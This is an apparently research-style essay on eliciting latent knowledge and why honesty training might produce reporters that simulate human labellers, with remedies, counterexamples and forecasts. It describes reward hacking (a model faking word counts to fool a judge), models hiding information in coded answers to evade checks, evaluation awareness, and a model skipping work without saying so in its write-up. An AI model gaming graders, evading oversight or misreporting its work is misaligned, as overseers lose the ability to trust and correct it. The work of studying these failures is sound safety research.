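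The reward model doesn't need advance information about whether the model broke a rule. In one experiment, the model had to write sentences with exact word counts, and the AI judge was bad at counting. The model learned to add "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have twelve words, which fooled the judge of the main answer. But its confessions became more accurate during training, even though an equally weak judge scored them.

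Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by how easy it is to check an admission. Let $h$ be the chance that the judge accepts an honest confession and $t$ the chance that it accepts a false denial. Honesty earns more reward when

$$h>t.$$

A judge that accepts half of all false denials still rewards honesty if it accepts more than half of honest confessions. An acceptance rate that high is plausible for the word counts, because a judge that missed the fault can check it once the model points it out.

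The inequality could easily fail in the vault. A judge who sees a perfect picture of the diamond might accept "nothing went wrong" 95% of the time and "the footage is false" only 30% of the time, because the judge has no evidence for the second answer. Training would then favour the answer the judge believes. So confessions should work best on faults that people could verify once they knew where to look, and those faults lie outside the knowledge gap. Barak and colleagues mention a related limit. A model might answer honestly when asked about a fault but say nothing about faults that nobody thought to ask about.

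In 2026, the reports that laboratories published with new models, called system cards, covered several kinds of honesty. Anthropic reports that hallucination and sycophancy are much lower in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4% on MASK, the test of honesty under pressure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's written reasoning discusses how it will be graded. This could reveal a model that works out its grader's opinion step by step, but it would miss one that does so without writing anything down. A model that thinks about its grader may also still answer honestly.

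None of these measures clearly covers questions whose answers the graders couldn't know. Tests of factual accuracy need an answer key. MASK doesn't need one to judge honesty, but a human simulator could pass it. Tests of confessions rely on bad behaviour that the researchers have defined and can recognise. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on real scientific requests, shows its judges what an agent did as well as what it claimed, because judging honesty requires both. Even so, the judges often disagreed. At least one of the three flagged overclaiming in 54.4% of runs, but all three did in only 12.9%.

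### Why the clearest form is hard to observe

The closest existing behaviour to human simulation is sycophancy about facts that the model demonstrably knows. The false answers in TruthfulQA and the persuasive false answers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues resemble human simulation, but imitation and ignorance could explain them. Even in the sycophancy cases, the user has already stated a belief. The clearest case would be a model that works out, without being told what its labellers believe, what they would wrongly conclude from the evidence, and reports that conclusion despite knowing it is false.

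To observe human simulation, researchers need to know a fact that lies in the knowledge gap. Friedl and colleagues describe two ways such a gap can arise. The AI may see something that people don't, or both may have the same data but only the AI can interpret it. In their example of the second, a drone sends people its camera footage and laser distance measurements. People can see the laser data but can't interpret it, so the AI may know the size and distance of objects much better than they do.

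Researchers could turn this into a test by measuring the objects beforehand and training the drone's reporter on labels from people who judged size by the camera. They would then ask about objects that look misleadingly large or small on camera, sometimes telling the model that its labellers also have a readable version of the laser data. If the reporter gave the true size only when the model was told this, and a probe found the true size in the model's internal activity either way, human simulation would be the best explanation.

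Such a test would still be staged, and Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes evaluations from real use, although this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. Researchers also can't stage a test using facts that no person knows. In ordinary use, labellers rarely notice a simulator's mistakes because they share them. If the truth comes out years later, developers will have to show that the model knew it at the time, because ignorance would otherwise explain the wrong answer just as well.

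## How better training changes the capability required

Developers can try to prevent a human simulator by improving the labels, checking answers against one another, or changing what the reporter can see. To rule out every simulator, a remedy would have to ensure that predicting the labellers' answers always scores worse than reporting honestly. Most remedies rule out one kind of simulator but allow another that needs more ability. They can still be worthwhile, because weaker models may lack that ability and the more capable simulator usually misses fewer thefts.

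### Labels from people who know more

Christiano and colleagues first consider asking a trusted person to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and bases a plan on number 9. An observer checks 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the footage is real. The operator's label is "tampering", so a reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong.

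A stronger simulator would check all hundred. It still works from the footage and the actions and uses only human concepts, but it reasons with them as thoroughly as it can instead of copying one person's incomplete search. Its reasoning is imperfect, but that doesn't give the direct translator an advantage. If the predictor correctly predicts a false picture in a clip, it must have taken the weakness into account, and a thorough reporter should be able to find the weakness too. If the predictor misses the weakness, the direct translator also gives the wrong answer.

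The reporter now needs much more ability than it would to predict how people interpret clear footage, because it has to find tampering that most people would overlook. The training fails when a trick depends on something people don't know, such as a transistor effect that corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. No operator could have planned that trick, so it never appears in training.

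AI assistants could fill some of these gaps by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and explaining the results. An operator who had learned about the transistor effect could use it to stage an attack and label the clip correctly. The thorough simulator would then fail because it lacks the concept. But a reporter that predicts what people would conclude with the assistants' help would pass.

Such a reporter would be harmless if assisted people could learn everything the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues doubt that they could, even with perfectly honest assistants, because gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with far less computation than any process that has to explain it. For example, a system that explains why a protein folds as it does might take much more computation to train than one that only predicts its shape. They want a remedy that needs few resources beyond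 those used for the original AI, so they can't assume that the assistants will be able to explain everything the predictor knows. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposals from a 2022 contest, acknowledges that a simulator of assisted people might be too slow or complex to arise, or might even answer every question correctly, but someone would still have to show that one of these is true.

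To illustrate the gain from better labels, suppose that of 100 thefts that fool an ordinary labeller, 50 use tricks a person could have devised, 30 rely on facts that assistants could teach people, and 20 rely on facts that nobody could learn in time.

| Reporter | Thefts missed |
|---|---|
| Simulator of an ordinary observer | 100 |
| Simulator that reasons thoroughly with human concepts | 50 |
| Simulator of people with AI help | 20 |
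| Direct translator | 0 |

In this example, better labels prevent four-fifths of the misses, but they don't produce an honest reporter. The benefit would shrink if the vault searched for plans the reporter approves, because the search would favour the 20 tricks that still work.

The impossibility theorem from Friedl and colleagues also covers improved labellers, as long as they are still fallible outside training. Better instruments remove some facts from the knowledge gap, but others are likely to remain. Their example is Neptune, whose position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846.

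### Extrapolating to a better labeller

Developers could also collect labels from a series of increasingly careful judges and hope that the model extrapolates to the truth. Let $H(n)$ be the $n$th judge's answer. The Alignment Research Center objects that a model trained on $H(1),\dots,H(N)$ might learn to simulate $H(M)$ for some $M$ larger than $N$, a judge who is better than any in training but still fallible. Tagging each label with its $n$ would stop the model from using one fixed judge throughout. But the model might then learn how the developers produced the labels for each tag, and behave badly when given a tag they could never have produced.

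Harris and colleagues, whose descriptions of evaluators reduced sycophancy about sums, also tried tags on political writing. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on slanted answers, each tagged with its slant, and then asked for answers under a new tag, "UNBIASED". An AI judge scored the results 64.8% for even-handedness, compared with 49.8% after training without tags and 49.4% after training with shuffled tags. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the new tag recovered a little under half of the even-handedness lost when training on slanted answers without tags.

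The model had already learned what "unbiased" meant and could do the sums, so these experiments don't test whether a tag can bring out an answer that no available judge could give.

### Letting people adopt the best predictive model

If gradient descent learns more efficiently than people do, people might use it to improve their own picture of the world. Imitative generalization is a proposed way to do this. It searches for a change $z$ to the human picture that roughly maximizes

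$$\log P_H(z)+\sum_i\log P_H(y_i\mid x_i,z).$$

Here $x_i$ is a situation and $y_i$ is what happened next. $P_H(z)$ is how plausible people find the change $z$, and $P_H(y_i\mid x_i,z)$ is the probability that people with AI help would give to the outcome after adopting $z$. A trained model stands in for the people during the search, because they couldn't try millions of changes themselves. Afterwards, people use the best $z$ to operate the vault and label the clips.

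A simulator of people who had only learned from assistants would get some of these labels wrong. Christiano and colleagues hope the search would add, for example, an account of transistors without changing the concepts of diamonds and robbers. In the worst case, the most predictive picture would drop those concepts, or keep the words but change their meanings without anyone noticing. People could then predict the footage very well without being able to tell whether the diamond was in the room.

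This is the ontology mismatch again, and it blocks the remedy for a new reason. People can't produce the labels that would separate the two reporters until they have a translation, and a reporter trained in the usual way to provide one might be a human simulator. If Wentworth is right that very different minds arrive at the same concepts, the search should keep something recognisable as a diamond, and imitative generalization would have a better chance. Christiano and colleagues regard it as even more speculative than training AI assistants, so it would still need a good deal of development.

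### Comparing answers across clips

The simulators described so far handle each clip separately, so developers could look for patterns across many clips that an honest account of the world wouldn't produce. Christiano and colleagues describe a case in which a robber takes the diamond unless the vault intervenes. The vault stops the robber in 1% of cases, and in another 1% it tampers with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond appears safe in about 2% of cases.

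Some of the plans read the same memory location over and over. The predictor has learned that this helps corrupt the camera, and gives these plans a 49% chance of tampering. People notice the repeated reading but don't know what it does, so they would still say 1%.

For these plans, the footage looks safe about half the time. A person watching it would think tampering and a successful defence equally likely. Either one would explain the footage, so the person would hardly ever infer both. The simulator's answers follow the same pattern.

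| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if the events were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | Under 1% | 6% |

Each of the simulator's answers looks reasonable, but together they imply that tampering and a successful defence almost never happen together. Developers could penalize that pattern without knowing which answers were wrong.

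A simulator would have to anticipate the checks to pass them. It could start from the human answers, search for sets of events that would look suspicious, and adjust its answers until none remained. It would need to know in which direction people's expectations were wrong, which seems to require running the predictor many times. However, a model only twice the size of the human model might reveal enough of the same errors. If the predictor were a trillion times larger than the human model, running this smaller model repeatedly would still take less compute than translating.

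Christiano and colleagues call this argument far from watertight. They compare the checks to questioning two witnesses who can't communicate. Keeping two stories consistent when neither witness knows what the other was asked can take vastly more computation than working out the single most convincing story. A reporter that doesn't know which clips developers will compare has a similar problem, so some check might make honesty the way to pass that takes the least computation. A badly chosen check could also penalize the translator, because people are sometimes wrong about which events tend to occur together.

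### Rewarding informative answers

The 2022 contest drew 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. It gave prizes to proposals that overcame every counterexample it had published, then described new counterexamples to the winning proposals.

Several entrants wanted to reward reporters for varied answers, because a simulator answers identically about any two clips that look the same. Developers could therefore favour answers that are hard to predict or sensitive to the predictor's internal state. A simulator can meet these criteria with hardly any extra ability by randomising its answers. When a viewer would be 90% sure that the diamond is safe, it answers "safe" nine times out of ten and "gone" otherwise, using the predictor's state as a random seed. Its answers then vary with the predictor's state,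 but this variation has no connection to the diamond's location.

Other entrants rewarded answers that help a second AI, for instance to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. Random guesses are much less useful for that. But a reporter could use its wording as a code, with "safe" meaning one thing to the second AI and "secure" another. Developers can standardize the wording and leave out irrelevant questions that people can't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. But they still have to ask about tampering, which people often can't settle either, so the reporter could use that answer as part of the code. The Alignment Research Center considered this harder for a reporter and gave prizes to proposals that only such a code could defeat.

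A stricter design makes the AI's predictions depend on answers in human terms. In *ELK Proposal*, the AI thinks for a while, encodes its conclusions as the beliefs of a simulated person, lets that person reason, and then decodes the result to finish its prediction. The AI uses the same encoding to answer questions. An encoder that passed on only what a labeller would believe would waste the simulated person's thinking time and make the predictions worse. Developers would randomly vary the timing to stop the encoder from being honest only when the prediction depended on it.

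The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger found a counterexample. The encoder could show the simulated person views from imaginary extra cameras. In training, these views would show what was happening and help with prediction about as much as a translation would. But the imaginary cameras could also fail to show a sufficiently clever theft, and the simulated person would then believe that the diamond was safe. For a system that already predicts video, rendering a few more views may not be much harder. The design also requires an accurate simulation of the labeller, and making the AI's thinking easier to encode could make the AI less accurate. The proposal's author estimated a 90% chance that every simple design has a counterexample.

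One prize-winning approach relied on gradual change, as does the hope that honesty learned early in training will last. Developers would start with a weak predictor and an honest reporter, then improve both in small steps. Slightly updating the honest reporter should be easier than replacing it with a simulator. The Alignment Research Center replied that a predictor might add a new way of modelling the world, like switching from modelling gliders to modelling individual cells in the Game of Life. The old reporter would not help with the new part, and a simulator might be easier to add. The resulting reporter could be honest about some facts and, for other facts, simulate what people believe.

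### Many reporters and one alarm

In their emergency plan for a powerful AI, Christiano and colleagues would treat an action as dangerous if any of their many reporters reported tampering. They expect a reporter that fails on unfamiliar clips to say what a person would say, which is usually reassuring, so a single alarming answer deserves attention even if every other reporter disagrees. This reasoning fails if training rewards any reporter for raising alarms or simply for being different.

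If each of 20 reporters had an independent 10% chance of being a translator, the chance of getting at least one would be 88%. But reporters that share training data and a predictor may well all learn the same rule, and then the chance could stay close to 10%. If each reporter also independently raised a false alarm on 1% of harmless plans, developers who rejected a plan after any alarm would reject 18% of harmless plans. Some contest entrants suggested keeping the reporters that agree with one another, but this could discard the only translator in the group.

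### Withholding information about people

Christiano and colleagues would also train some reporters on data that the predictor hadn't seen, to keep it unsure of what the labellers can detect. Suppose a reporter can use the predictor's knowledge of a theft and assigns probability $u$ to the labellers noticing it. To match as many labels as possible, the reporter should answer "gone" whenever $u$ is above one half. Uncertainty about the labellers can therefore favour the honest answer. This won't help with a theft based on physics that no person knows, because $u$ is then close to zero for any labeller. Keeping a language model ignorant of human abilities is also hard when it has learned from human writing.

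Some entrants proposed compressing the predictor's state so that the reporter could answer questions but couldn't infer what a person would believe. The Alignment Research Center pointed out that the compressor could simulate the person itself and pass on only the person's conclusions. The simplest way to do that would require listing every possible world, and the Center agreed that compression seems to make a bad reporter's job harder.

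Other training methods would penalize a reporter if its internal workings helped another model predict people. A human simulator could avoid the penalty by scrambling its workings. This would require a more complicated way of computing the same answers, but no better understanding of people.

### Reviews that use hidden information

*Split Personality Training* applies the idea behind the operator's labels to existing language models. It trains a second persona, stored in a small set of extra weights that stay off while the model does its normal work. After the model answers, the researchers turn these weights on and the persona reviews the answer for misconduct. The researchers recognised that if someone who saw only the answer could have written the training reviews, the persona's easiest strategy would be to simulate that reviewer.

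They therefore gave the model each task twice, once with a neutral instruction and once with one that encouraged bad behaviour, such as an instruction to avoid upsetting the author of an essay. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw both instructions and both answers before writing a review, a comparison that an outside reviewer wouldn't have had.

The main test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to exploit invented flaws in its reward and to deny doing so. One flaw was a supposed preference for mentioning countries' populations.

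| Reviewer | Answers exploiting a flaw that it detected | Other answers that it cleared |
|---|---|---|
| The model without the persona | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama, reading the same answers | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with the best persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

A persona whose training left out every topic related to exploiting rewards was just as accurate overall. The persona must have had information that ordinary Llama lacked, although ordinary Llama's 46.1% shows that many of the answers looked suspicious to an outsider too.

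In a separate experiment, the researchers estimated how much a persona depends on such outside clues. They trained one on a Gemma model's own answers, then attached the wrong instructions to the test answers, which lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points. When they trained and tested Gemma on answers from a Qwen model, whose reasoning it couldn't access, the same swap lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. They attribute these 4.5 points to surface clues and the other 4.7 to Gemma's knowledge of its own reasoning. This split is a rough estimate, since the two sets of answers may also differ in other ways.

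A simulator could pass this training by predicting what a reviewer with both instructions would write. This would require it to work out how the model would have answered under the other instruction, which is close to knowing why the model answered as it did. Simulation and honesty therefore overlap more here than in the vault example. A simulator would still answer differently from an honest model wherever the better-informed reviewer was wrong. People had planted the hidden facts in the model for the main test, so the test doesn't show that the persona would report a fact nobody knows.

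### Models that explain activations

A more direct approach is to train a model to read another model's activations, the numbers that model computes while processing text. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in words. An activation oracle has much the same job as the reporter in the vault example, so it matters where its training answers come from.

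Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions the target model had received, such as what tone to take. Others were yes-or-no questions from existing sets, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words before or after the passage that produced the activations. Those answers came from ordinary text, so nobody had to judge them.

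With these sources, people don't have to say what an activation means, but simulation is still possible. Someone who had read the original text could answer most of the questions, or at least guess well, so an oracle could reconstruct the text from the activations and answer as a reader would. A human simulator in the vault example likewise reconstructs the footage and answers as a viewer would.

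To test whether the oracles could do more than reconstruct text, Karvonen and colleagues used models with secrets that appeared nowhere in the text. Some had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracles identified the word only 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. When the secret was a coded instruction the model was following, the oracles identified it 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. The oracles had never trained on activations from models altered in this way, so they had learned to do more than reconstruct text. Training took 10 GPU hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 GPU hours for one with 70 billion.

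Further training an oracle on the activations of a model with secrets can make it worse at finding those secrets. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained this way can develop blind spots for particular concepts. Developers also can't rely on an oracle's stated confidence to tell when it is wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) finds that this confidence can be almost unrelated to whether the answer is correct. Some researchers ask an oracle for several answers and keep those that mostly agree. This can remove randomly invented answers, but a simulator might give the same wrong answer every time.

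Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders, also from 2026, combine a model that describes an activation in words with one that reconstructs the activation from the description. If training rewards only accurate reconstruction, there is no labeller to simulate. The design resembles the contest proposals that rewarded answers for being useful to another AI, and it may have the same weakness, because a description could carry information in a code that people don't notice.

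Christiano and colleagues argued in 2021 that reading a model's internals and training a reporter are closely related problems. A researcher who finds a neuron that seems to represent the diamond must still rule out that it represents what people believe about the diamond. The neuron's connections to other neurons might show which of the two it represents. But if the concept is spread across much of the network in a complicated way, the researcher can see the structure they hoped to find even when it isn't there.

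### What each remedy requires of a simulator

The extra ability that a simulator needs varies widely between remedies, and few of them have experimental support.

| Remedy | What a simulator must now be able to do | Main cost | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from the person who planned the tampering | Find hidden tampering by reasoning thoroughly with human concepts | Skilled operators and staged attacks | Theoretical argument |
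| AI-assisted labellers | Predict what people would conclude with that help | Honest assistants, which may cost more to train than the original AI | Theoretical argument |
| Tags for better labellers | Predict how judgments change with the tag | Labels of known quality | Two small experiments, with partial success |
| Imitative generalization | Reason with the parts of the new model that people can still interpret | A large search, and possibly the loss of familiar concepts | Theoretical argument |
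| Consistency checks | Anticipate the checks and remove suspicious patterns | Many comparisons, and some penalties for honest answers | Theoretical argument |
| Rewarding varied answers | Guess, using the predictor's state as a random seed | Little | Theoretical argument |
| Making the predictor depend on the answers | Hide information in the answers or render imaginary cameras | Less accurate prediction, and sometimes a simulated labeller | Theoretical argument |
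| Many reporters with one alarm | Arise in every reporter, so that all of them miss the same theft | More training and more false alarms | Theoretical argument |
| Withholding information about people | Guess what unfamiliar labellers could detect, or disguise its own workings | Less data for the predictor | Theoretical argument |
| Split Personality Training | Predict a reviewer who has seen both instructions | Paired answers and detailed reviews | Yes, mainly on a model with planted faults |
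| Activation oracles | Reconstruct the text and answer as a reader would | About a million examples and modest computing time | Yes, on planted secrets, with mixed success |

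## Forecasting when honesty training breaks

Human simulation causes harm only when three conditions hold together: the model can simulate its labellers, training has selected that way of answering, and people rely on the model's answers about facts in the knowledge gap, where labellers can be wrong. Capable models may already meet the first condition if a rough model of human beliefs is enough. Honesty training could then fail early, but only once the other two conditions also hold.

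### Why the last condition sets the date

Suppose developers number their generations of models, and let each $t$ below be the first generation in which a condition holds. If every condition continues to hold afterwards, then

$$t_{\text{failure}}=\max(t_{\text{ability}},\;t_{\text{selection}},\;t_{\text{gap}}).$$

If models can simulate their labellers from generation 2, training selects simulators from generation 3, and humans can no longer understand the vault's plans from generation 7, then honesty training fails in generation 7. A forecaster who thought models couldn't simulate labellers until generation 5 would also predict failure in generation 7. The low capability requirement matters more to a forecaster who expected false answers to begin with strategic deception, for instance in generation 10, and who should move that forecast three generations earlier.

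The condition about selection can also stop holding, because developers train a new reporter for each generation of models. Burns and colleagues warn that future models could have inductive biases qualitatively different from today's, so a result about what training selects in one generation may not carry over to the next.

### A worked forecast for one generation

The probabilities in this example are invented. Let the chance that a generation of models can simulate its labellers be 0.9. If it can, let the chance that training selects the simulator be 0.3. If both are true, let the chance that people rely on the model for an important question in the knowledge gap be 0.8. The chance of failure through simulation is then

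$$0.9\times0.3\times0.8=0.216.$$

The three conditions don't have to be independent, because each probability already assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Now add a 0.1 chance that honesty training fails through strategic deception, independently of the first route. The chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-0.216)(1-0.1)\approx0.29.$$

A forecaster who considered only strategic deception would have said 0.10. One who accepted that simulation could happen, but thought it needed a rare ability and put the chance of a model having it at 0.2 instead of 0.9, would have said 0.14. So the argument about capability can double or triple a forecast. Once a forecaster accepts it, further evidence that models can predict people adds little, because 0.9 is already close to 1.

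| Input | Value in the example | Lower and higher guesses | Total chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model can simulate its labellers | 0.9 | 0.7 to 1 | 25% to 32% |
| Training selects the simulator | 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.9 | 13% to 68% |
| Important questions fall in the knowledge gap | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1 | 22% to 34% |
| Strategic deception | 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.3 | 22% to 45% |

Selection matters most to the total because its plausible range is so wide. In experiments, models have largely ignored some supervisors' mistakes and copied others almost completely, so it is hard to rule out a value near either end. But a 10-point increase in the probability of deception adds 7.8 points to the total, compared with 6.5 for selection, because the example treats deception as needing no other condition.

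The 0.1 for deception could easily be too low. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger recalls estimating in early 2024 the probability that models would become catastrophically misaligned in each of three ways: 5–10% from learning to predict text, 10–15% from later training that accidentally selects a harmful persona, and 20–25% from training by reward on long tasks in the world. By late 2025, Hubinger had lowered the first to 1–5%. If the three were independent, the chance of at least one would now be roughly 29–39%. These figures cover all future models and more kinds of misbehaviour than lying, so they can't simply replace a figure for one generation, but they make 0.3 a reasonable upper guess in the table.

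### What correlation changes

The two routes to failure, human simulation and strategic deception, are probably not independent. Christiano and colleagues expect a real solution to the simulator problem to help with strategic deception too, so developers without such a solution are exposed to both. A single reporter might be unable to fail in both ways at once, though, because a reporter that always gives the labeller's answer isn't choosing its answers to serve a goal.

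For the total, this matters less than one might expect. The chance of at least one failure is

$$0.216+0.1-P(\text{both}).$$

The total must be between 0.216 and 0.316, however deception and simulation failures are correlated. It would be 0.216 if deception occurred only in generations where simulation also caused a failure, and 0.316 if the two never occurred together.

Correlation affects the total chance of failure less than it affects what developers should conclude when they find one of the failures. Suppose deception has a 0.3 chance in generations where simulation causes a failure, while its overall chance stays at 0.1. The total chance of failure falls to 0.25, but developers who discover a harmful simulator should triple their estimate for deception. If they could somehow establish that simulation had caused no failure, they should lower that estimate to about 0.045.

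Failures are also correlated across generations. If each of five generations had a separate 0.216 chance of failing through simulation, the chance of at least one failure would be 70%. But the 0.3 may be the probability that this kind of training favours simulators at all, which would be the same for every generation. The chance of at least one failure in five generations would then be just under 30%, and it would never exceed 30% however many generations followed. Two forecasters who agree on every number for the next model can therefore differ by 40 percentage points on the chance of a failure in the next five.

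### Why failure may come subject by subject

The knowledge gap opens at different times in different subjects. With the same chances of ability and selection as before, a subject with a 10% chance of having important questions in the gap has a 2.7% chance of failure, while one with a 90% chance has a 24% chance of failure. The gap can also open without the model learning anything new. If AI systems produce ten times as much work and the number of reviewers stays the same, each piece gets a tenth of the attention, and reviewers can no longer find out some facts that they once could have.

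*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Honesty training should break earliest on fuzzy tasks where human judgment is also systematically wrong.

*Mathematics*

In September 2026, OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. Cook (2026) points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that OpenAI also released a formal proof in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result of that check doesn't depend on whether mathematicians find the proof convincing. If developers used such results as labels, a reporter that predicted mathematicians' opinions would be penalized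 whenever those opinions were wrong. It could get a perfect score only by predicting what the checker would accept, which for this question is almost the same as answering honestly.

The checker can replace human judgment only on the exact statement written in Lean. People still have to judge whether that statement means what they intended, although this is usually much less work than judging a whole proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run some tests before relying on AI-written Lean code.

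Other questions about the same proof still need a human labeller. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written one. They distinguish finding any formal proof of a correctly translated theorem from translating a whole text faithfully, which is much harder. Lean can confirm the first but not the second, since an AI can change the argument until Lean accepts it. So a model might be reliable about whether the theorem is true, because a checker supplied those labels, and still act as a human simulator when asked whether the written argument is sound.

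Coverage is incomplete too. According to Xena, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 45% came with some Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that papers with Lean code are more reliable, because three papers picked at random would all have lacked it about 17% of the time.

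*Safety research*

Research on whether AI systems are safe is nearly the opposite case. Developers want to know whether a model would do something harmful once people rely on it, but they can't safely find out by letting it try. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* compares this with nineteenth-century physics, when most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether". They changed their minds only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. A human simulator trained on physicists' answers in 1880 would have answered that the aether existed, even if its predictor had worked out otherwise.

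Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes examples of this kind of work. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, gave Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long, difficult tasks, many of them hard to check with a program. In a small research project to reproduce a published experiment on language models, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts without saying so in its write-up. Greenblatt's impression was that the apparent quality of the models' work was improving faster than its actual quality. This is one user's experience, not a measurement, and Greenblatt notes that people who use the models for ordinary programming would probably see much less of it.

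When Greenblatt asked whether the model had followed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. A simulator of a satisfied reader would not do that, so this case isn't human simulation either. Greenblatt suspects that graders had rewarded work that merely looked complete. The case still shows how easily people can approve false impressions in a field like this, and those approvals are the predictable label errors that favour a simulator.

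An early failure of honesty training in safety research would be especially harmful, because developers may use one generation of models to judge whether the next is safe. If they ask a human simulator whether its successor will be honest, it will predict what they would conclude from the evidence they have seen, and they could easily mistake that prediction for an independent judgment.

### Why there may be little warning

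A simulator looks honest wherever people can check its answers. Let a translator and a simulator each have the same chance of passing a test on such questions. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{simulator}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{translator}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{simulator})}{P(\text{translator})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{simulator})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{translator})},$$

and the last fraction is 1. If a developer starts out thinking that a simulator is 30% likely and a translator 70%, those figures should be the same after a thousand passes. The tests can rule out ignorance and crude biases, which is useful, but the impossibility theorem from Friedl and colleagues applies even to a model that has passed every one of them.

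Running more tests won't help if they all use questions that people can answer, because they will all miss a simulator. If each of ten tests instead had an independent 50% chance of missing it, all ten would miss it only about once in a thousand tries.

The lack of clear failures so far may also be weak evidence about what honesty training selects. In late 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argued that developers had not yet really faced the problem of overseeing systems smarter than themselves, because people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly. If that was right, a human simulator would have had few chances to fail visibly.

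The human simulator helps explain why Christiano and colleagues fear a sudden breakdown in honesty training soon after AI passes human level. The reporter can give correct answers for years, then start giving wrong ones under the same rule once the predictor learns things that the labellers can't. If the vault is also searching for plans that the reporter approves, it may start choosing plans that involve tampering as soon as it can find one that people would miss.

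In their caricature of messy models, the problem appears at $10^{12}$ parameters instead of $10^9$. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so it would delay the problem by ten years if models doubled in size every year, or five if they doubled every six months. However, the delay applies only to the argument that translation becomes too long as the predictor grows. It doesn't protect against predictable label errors, or against a reporter that reuses the predictor's model of people. They also doubt that messiness makes it easier to train an honest reporter, and think it may make it harder.

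Developers could get earlier warning by deliberately creating a knowledge gap. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests using tasks that experts can judge easily but non-experts can't, or research problems solved after the model's training data ended, so the model can't have read the answers. Developers could then count how many of the labellers' mistakes a reporter repeats, as with Burns and colleagues' idea of using children as labellers. Both tests would provide evidence about what training selects before the gap opens for experts, though neither can cover facts that no person knows.

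AI reviewers provide less reliable warnings. Redwood Research's post reports that they often missed cheating unless their instructions specified what kind to look for, and that even then misleading write-ups sometimes persuaded them.

### Published forecasts

A brief search found no published forecast of the capability level at which honesty training would fail by producing a human simulator. The closest are two questions on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, though neither price can be converted into the probability that a given model will answer falsely. *Will ELK still be a major problem by Oct 20, 2026* stood at 74% in December 2025. It can resolve "yes" even if eliciting knowledge turns out to be easy in some current models, as long as there is no strong reason to expect the same of much more powerful ones. Its price therefore mostly reflects how likely traders think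 it is that researchers will solve the problem or stop caring about it. *Will Jacob Pfau think that the Eliciting Latent Knowledge research program has…* asks whether the research will have produced a significant result by the same date, and stood at 31% in October 2025.

In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt made forecasts about the related problems of overselling and cheating. He gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks similar to those in the post, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. But he thought it "very likely" that similar behaviour would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work. These forecasts depend on how hard the work is to check, and the tasks get harder as models improve. The difficulty of checking is probably a better guide than capability alone, because the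 same model could be reliable about theorems and unreliable about safety.

A usable forecast of human simulation must specify the subject, the labellers and their tools, the training method and the measurement. For example, someone might predict that when the first model to outperform specialist doctors at diagnosis is given honesty training on medical students' labels, it will repeat at least half of the students' common mistakes. Researchers could test that prediction while specialists can still supply the answers.

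### Observations that should change a forecast

Because selection has the widest range, evidence about it should move a forecast most. Suppose an experiment gives a result that is three times as likely if training selects simulators as if it doesn't. The 0.3 for selection in the worked example should then rise to 0.56, and the total from 0.29 to 0.46. An equally strong result in the other direction would lower the 0.3 to 0.125 and the total to 0.18.

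| Observation | Input it affects | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| With the facts fixed, a reporter's answer changes when its labellers can see more | Selection | Up, strongly |
| Larger models repeat more of their human labellers' common mistakes after honesty training | Selection | Up |
| Larger models repeat fewer of them, although they can predict them better | Selection | Down |
| Training on people's labels makes a model much better at predicting those people's errors | Ability, and selection when labels are flawed | Up, slightly |
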